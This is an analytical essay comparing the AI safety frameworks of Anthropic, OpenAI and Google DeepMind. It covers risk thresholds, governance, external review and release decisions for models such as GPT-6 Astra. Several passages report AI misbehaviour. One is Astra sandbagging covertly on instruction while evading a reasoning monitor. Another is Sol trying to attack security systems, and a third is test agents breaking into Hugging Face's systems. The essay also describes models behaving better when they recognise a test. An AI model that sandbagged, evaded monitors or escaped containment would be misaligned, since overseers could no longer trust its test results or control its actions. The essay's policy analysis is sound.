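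For each danger in the table, Anthropic must explain how the harm could occur, present evidence on its models' abilities and behaviour, describe its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must say whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendation to the industry. It also reviews its record since the last report, including changes to safeguards, missed Roadmap goals and decisions to use new models internally. It then gives an overall assessment and explains "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify the risks.

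Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of this reasoning. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as promoting medical and scientific uses of AI, developing safety methods that others could copy, and informing governments about the dangers.

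With risks this low, the decision depended little on the benefits. Anthropic expects the benefits to matter more as risks rise, and the argument will then be harder to trust. If the main benefit is that Anthropic stays among the leading developers, every competitive release provides it, so it could justify one release after another. Anthropic says there are limits to what it would do to keep that position, but it doesn't specify a level of risk at which it would give it up.

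Under version 2.2, Anthropic assessed risk against a rule it had already written. If it could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to apply the required safeguards or hold the model back. Version 3.4 has no such general rule. In a single document, Anthropic estimates the residual risk, decides whether it is tolerable and gives its reasons for proceeding, so in practice it chooses the acceptance criterion after seeing the results. The recommendations to the industry do set a standard in advance, but Anthropic usually only has to disclose that it has fallen short of it.

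By contrast, the European drafters removed the cost-benefit route from their Code. Anthropic uses separate documents, such as its compliance framework for California, to address legal duties that go beyond its policy, so it may apply a stricter rule in Europe than the one in its policy.

Anthropic does not have to wait for a Risk Report to release a model. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For an internal model, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the risks are significantly greater. When a model is a smaller advance, Anthropic can rely on a comparison with an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it relied partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

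The reports have revealed facts that a simple statement of compliance could have hidden. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). At least five of those months fell under the old policy, version 2.2, whose firmer wording had not prevented the lapse.

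### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.4 keeps part of the old promise for "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

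The appendix thus leaves Anthropic free to proceed in the scenario that worries it most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Both commitments to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, so Anthropic is also free to proceed when it lacks the information to tell which scenario it is in, which it admits will often happen. In May 2025, by contrast, uncertainty was a reason not to release a model without stronger safeguards.

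Anthropic has extra duties if it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is small while industry-wide risk is high. It must still state the absolute risk, compare its safeguards with competitors', and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties at least make it harder for risk to rise unnoticed from one release to the next.

### Who decides and who checks

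Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members, but only after the decision. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

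In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power, in version 3.2 of the policy, to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust must also receive regular briefings. The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy but does not need its consent.

At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

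Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and may publish anything that is not confidential. But they can receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for comments within another 30 days, so a review will normally come after the decision.

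There have been several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, all by METR. The first covered a 2025 pilot report and was published as *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR published its criticism of the staff survey as part of its review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. The review did not cover that report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

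Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal text. Anthropic could have vetoed this review and the one in May, although the policy's rules for compulsory reviews give it no such power. It did not use the veto or redact anything.

These exercises were voluntary because Anthropic had not concluded that any of the models covered was highly capable. The Trust had also not requested a review of the August report when it came out, as the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published its comments two to three months after the reports, when the models had long been in use.

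### The dispute over version 3.0

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who relied on the promise to pause when taking a job at Anthropic, or when arguing that stricter laws were unnecessary, cannot go back and change that decision. The objection also applies to other companies' frameworks, because if the first developer to make such a promise withdraws it before keeping it becomes difficult, the same promise from a competitor is less credible.

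Anthropic's simplest reply is that it always intended the policy to be "a living document". This reply is weak, because a warning that details may change does not cover dropping the central promise. In 2023, Anthropic itself singled out the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

The argument about competition is a better reply. If a lone pause would make the world less safe, people who relied on the promise because they cared about safety have some reason to want it changed. But Anthropic conceded in its first Risk Report that it is not obvious whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers the total risk, so the effect of slowing down is also uncertain. Anthropic could also have kept the general rule from its 2023 policy and widened that policy's emergency exception, instead of making delay the exception.

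In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) defends the company's record more generally, writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That may be a reason to trust the company's judgement, but the old policy was valuable because outsiders did not have to rely on that judgement alone.

The charge that Anthropic broke its promise seems justified. It is harder to say how much safety was lost, because Anthropic had never specified most of the safeguards for the levels where keeping the promise would have required serious sacrifice.

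### The threshold of November 2026

Within nine months Anthropic reached the threshold on which most of its remaining commitments depend. Under version 3.4, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress even more.

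Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year (nine times nine).

Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 to clarify that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. On 5 November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its assessment of what Anthropic had written in August about automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

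METR had much better access this time, and it published a broader study alongside the review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

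On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

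Anthropic's commitments to delay can apply as soon as a highly capable model is imminent, provided that Anthropic also has the required evidence about its competitors. The rule on external review applies only once a Risk Report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a voluntary pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and presents the company's recent steps as voluntary first moves towards the slower pace that he wants legislation to require. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, lets the company pause whenever it sees fit but has no rule for when a voluntary pause should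 end.

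## OpenAI: safeguards tied to High and Critical capability

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to release a model with High capability in a dangerous field only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the level above, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place during development. OpenAI has kept this kind of general rule, which Anthropic gave up in February 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It therefore released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical, under version 2.

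### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI sets thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It includes a field only if a model's ability in it could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure that ability. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

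These criteria exclude some dangers that the European Code covers. In version 2, OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it now handles mainly through its usage rules. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which have no thresholds. That list also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the ability to undermine safeguards.

A High model significantly increases a danger that already exists, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger without a ready precedent:

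| Field | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment |
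| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or for several months produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 | Strong security |

At the Critical level in any of the three fields, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

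### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower investigations such as laboratory studies or outside testing. The group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not just the test scores.

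If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, present evidence that the safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk. OpenAI can argue that malicious users are not a serious danger because these users cannot get the model to help, because monitoring will catch them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. It can argue that a misaligned model is not a serious danger because the model cannot act alone, reliably follows human values or instructions, lacks the access to do damage, or works under oversight that would stop it. The evidence might include how much effort testers needed to get past the safeguards, or how many staged attacks the monitors caught.

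OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure of success for each safeguard and a level that the safeguard must reach. The framework does not contain those levels, so its only acceptance criterion is the phrase "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 came out, objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could publish the required levels before each release, although it could not realistically have set them in 2025 for safeguards it had not yet invented.

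The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The people who want to launch a product could therefore overrule the advisory group, and only the board could stop them.

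### The adjustment clause

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area".

The clause requires OpenAI to judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide information that supports this.

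The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is probably the most useful limit, because it would at least alert outsiders to the change. The limit on overall risk is weakest when a competitor has been most reckless. If anyone can already get dangerous help from the competitor's model, a second source adds less risk, and OpenAI can more easily conclude that the increase is not meaningful. The third limit stops two developers with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards below each other's, but it lets OpenAI's safeguards fall to just above those of a careless competitor. Anthropic's appendix on competitors, by contrast, describes when Anthropic would delay a model.

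Competitors can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three limits do not expressly apply to this judgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could make a release easier without OpenAI having to announce that influence.

### How Astra passed

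OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the results of the whole process for one model. In biology, OpenAI assumed that one of a novice's main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, and it gave Astra four tests of that skill:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on failed virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
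| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the test of hands-on knowledge, the threshold is the score from always choosing the experts' most common answer. In the other three tests, it is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores.

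Astra passed three of the four tests with refusals counted as correct, but only two on its actual answers. Counting refusals this way provides a safety margin. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High capability. It also thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative.

OpenAI then used four tests of biological design to check whether Astra had Critical capability. Astra came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its best scores on the other three tests were further from their thresholds: 0.40 against 0.60 for the effects of protein mutations, 0.45 against 0.75 for how readily bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals, and 12.58 against 9.40 for viral evolution, where lower is better. OpenAI concluded that High safeguards were enough in biology.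 Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI described their thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, although it had surveyed 14 outside experts. It published the new thresholds together with the results, so outsiders cannot confirm that it chose the thresholds before seeing the results.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement. One test used 41 bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, which was below the indicative threshold.

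A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if the model did not underperform deliberately. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on such a test and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of those the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to, but it weakens any conclusion that a model is safe because it failed a test.

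Astra's cyber results were less ambiguous. OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of widely used software and let it work without guidance. In 29 hours, it built a working attack on a browser version that lacked some protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's published evidence covers fewer targets than that seems to imply, so OpenAI probably chose the rating with some caution.

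OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two dangers that the company's cyber safeguards had to address. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added classifiers and monitoring, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In a set of attempts to get round the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. To guard against harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. It also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

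OpenAI collected the evidence in an internal Safeguards Report. The advisory group made its recommendation, the leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. *Path to Astra* presents the improvement over Sol but not the refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so readers cannot check the safeguards against a standard. OpenAI based its case on these safeguards and did not invoke the adjustment clause.

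### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would follow the framework by slowing development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework calls for a halt.

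Version 2 contains no Critical standard to compare the stricter requirements with. OpenAI can argue that these requirements were themselves the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. It wrote many of them in the weeks after an accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while already developing the model that had to meet it.

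After the accident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used.

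Astra's rating also affects how OpenAI meets its legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the European Code and Californian law, although the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Under it, OpenAI deploys a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels only after adding safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The highest of the framework's three cyber tiers has the same definition as Critical, so Astra has reached the top tier. The European Code requires at least one tier above what the model can do. Unless OpenAI has added a tier since May, its public framework no longer has such a tier for cyber offence.

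### Conditions before and during training

Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face accident, was rated High, so the framework's strictest rules on development did not apply to it. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The accident showed that conditions that apply only before release cannot prevent accidents during testing, and that conditions tied to a model's rating fail if the rating comes too late.

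OpenAI responded by adding conditions at earlier stages. By 18 August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.

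OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

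*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's training safety guidelines would work. The team planning a training run makes a case explaining how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it. A colleague then writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

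On paper, this gives safety staff more power over training than the Preparedness Framework gives them over release. The head of safety could stop a training run alone, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend against a release. But the guidelines are early, OpenAI was still putting them into practice, and as 卜 describes them, they do not set a level of risk at which a reviewer must use the veto. The dissent report will be useful only if staff feel free to object, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October have said they fear the affair discouraged open disagreement.

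OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage instead of by capability level. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, and the model's output then ends within 35 seconds. These measures are easier to test than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently. But the 35-second limit runs from the order, so it would not have helped in the week when OpenAI did not know about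 the break-in.

### The proposal for shared limits

These conditions bind only OpenAI, which bears the consequences of any delay. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, explains that the limits would rise as people become more capable and more confident in the safeguards. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model.

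Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Under common rules, each company would know what the others had to do. If this worked, OpenAI would have less need for its adjustment clause, and Anthropic would lose its main reason for not promising to pause. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

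OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each word that comes next, its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have 1. One advantage is that developers can measure perplexity during training, before they have built a product or know what the model can be used for. To compare models fairly, though, developers would have to use the same text, and none of the models could have been trained on it.

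A limit on perplexity alone might also be easy to get around. A developer could stop improving its model's text prediction just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in the summer, to make the model much better at hacking. OpenAI's other proposed tests might catch this, but they would then have to provide much of the protection that the limit was meant to provide.

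## Google DeepMind: a release decision written into the risk assessment

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the release decision the final step of its risk assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company identifies the risks, tests the model, adds safeguards, estimates the residual risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. It calls this last step the "risk acceptance determination", almost the same name as in the third draft of the European Code.

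### Critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which are levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

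Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind puts no figure on either word, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers. The levels are now as follows:

| Level | What the model can do | Uses that require an acceptable residual risk | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
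| Weapons (tracked) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm | External | None specified |
| Weapons (critical) | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External | 2+ |
| Cyber (critical) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | External | 2+ |
| Manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | External | 2+ |
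| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Can use details of its setting and evade basic oversight so well that it might significantly undermine human control | External and high-risk internal | None specified |
| Research acceleration (critical) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | External and high-risk internal | 3 |
| Research automation (critical) | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | External and high-risk internal | 4, if the whole industry adopts it |

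The security levels follow RAND's scale. Level 2+ is RAND's second level plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

All seven levels have an acceptance criterion in Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the levels for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and had no explicit criterion. Version 3.0 introduced the criteria for the other levels with "if, for example", so they were only examples of when a risk might be acceptable. Version 3.1 drops "for example". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, names the tracked levels and the stricter security as the two main changes, but the new criterion for misalignment seems just as important for release decisions.

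A model at the stealth level meets this criterion if Google DeepMind either finds that safeguards have made the residual risk acceptable or judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The judgement about propensities is more doubtful because the evidence for it comes largely from the model's behaviour in tests. A model at this level is by definition good at discovering details of its situation, so it may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

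### From the first test to the decision

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It tests the model on specific threats, using suitable tools and computing power to bring out what the model can do. It can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it would accept the risk even from a model that had reached one of the levels.

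For each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold slightly lower as a safety margin, because a model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. An alert does not block a release, but the company must judge how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

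Google DeepMind needs to fully assess a later version of the same model only if it has become materially more capable and the company believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Under version 3.0 of the framework, a material gain in capability was enough to require a full assessment. The new rule avoids some unnecessary testing, but the company now has to predict roughly what an assessment would find before deciding whether to do one. It may use lighter tests to help predict this.

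If a model has reached a level, staff develop safeguards against its misuse or misbehaviour, try to defeat them, and estimate the residual risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case.

A model below every level passes automatically, on the grounds that it lacks the ability to contribute substantially to serious harm. A model that has reached a level passes only if its weights are secure enough and its safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level".

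The second requirement is circular, since it amounts to accepting the residual risk if the safeguards have made it acceptable. Google DeepMind adds a list of considerations, including how well the safeguards work and how severe related incidents have been. For misuse, the company also considers how widely it will release the model and what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, the company can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Google DeepMind sets none of the limits on this argument that OpenAI sets on its adjustment clause.

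It does not list competitors' models among the considerations for safeguards at the stealth and research levels. That is sensible, because a competitor's poorly controlled model does not make Google's model easier to control.

The security requirement is also flexible. A model can pass without the recommended security if it is as well protected as other models with similar capabilities, or if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly are greater than the risks. Google DeepMind argues that its recommended security levels are of limited use unless all leading developers adopt them. Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave up its promise to pause, but Google DeepMind had built the exception into its rule.

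### Internal use and approval

For the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels, the requirement on residual risk applies only to external deployment. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. For the stealth and research levels, the requirement also covers "high-risk" internal deployment, meaning use in work that could enable a severe threat, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

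Version 3.0 used the phrase "large scale internal deployment" instead. The new wording covers a small team that uses a model to build security systems, which the old wording might not have covered. But it may not cover thousands of employees using a model for ordinary work, even though that would give a misaligned model more opportunities to do damage.

Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before a model's first external release, but sets no such deadline for internal use. Staff could therefore use a new model for high-risk work before anyone knows whether it has reached a capability level. The company tests models throughout development "as appropriate", so it may find out in time, but it does not commit to finding out before such use begins.

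METR counted Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting both deployment and development, but under version 3.1 the condition on development is weak because it concerns only security. The company may continue developing a model, however dangerous, if it considers the weights secure enough.

Before an external or high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached a level, "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable. Google DeepMind doesn't name this body or its members. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. At OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders at least know that the chief executive is responsible for the decision.

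If the governance function finds the risk unacceptable, Google DeepMind does not deploy the model, and staff can improve the safeguards and try again. The company may update its assessment of a model already in use after an incident, but it does not set out steps for restricting or withdrawing a model. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments where this would help.

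### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an early warning and a late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, when Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was in force. According to the AI Agent Index, Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the first levels for cyber autonomy and for helping human attackers. It also found the model below both levels for instrumental reasoning, which it tested to see whether the model might deceive its overseers.

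The cyber tests did set off an early warning, but the model had not reached the critical level, so the framework did not prevent its release. Almost a year later, a stronger model had also crossed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026). The first warning may have come early, or Google DeepMind may have changed the alert threshold or the tests in between. Either way, outsiders cannot tell from an alert how much further a model can improve before the company has to add safeguards.

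The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about publishing the evidence. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released the model without a safety report. Critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

A week later, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which postponed the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available and described a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, an AI governance expert called the six-page card "meager". Google planned one full report per model family, and the expert also worried that it might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the base model.

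Google's later documentation was better. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Google had reported numerical results on biological and chemical dangers, with comparisons to other models and to people. The institute rated the detail as moderate, compared with high for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Some British lawmakers still objected to the delay, calling it "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in a letter covered by Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's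 testing body), had tested Gemini 2.5.

The reply addresses whether outsiders tested the model but not why the public had to wait for the results. A preview open to the public carries much the same risk of misuse as a full release, so the model's preview status would be a weak defence of the delay. The delay was especially unhelpful because Google DeepMind's release decision is the conclusion of its risk assessment. Until the company publishes the assessment, outsiders cannot see why it considered the release acceptable. Even version 3.1 sets no deadline for publishing an assessment.

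### How Google presented the Gemini 4 decision

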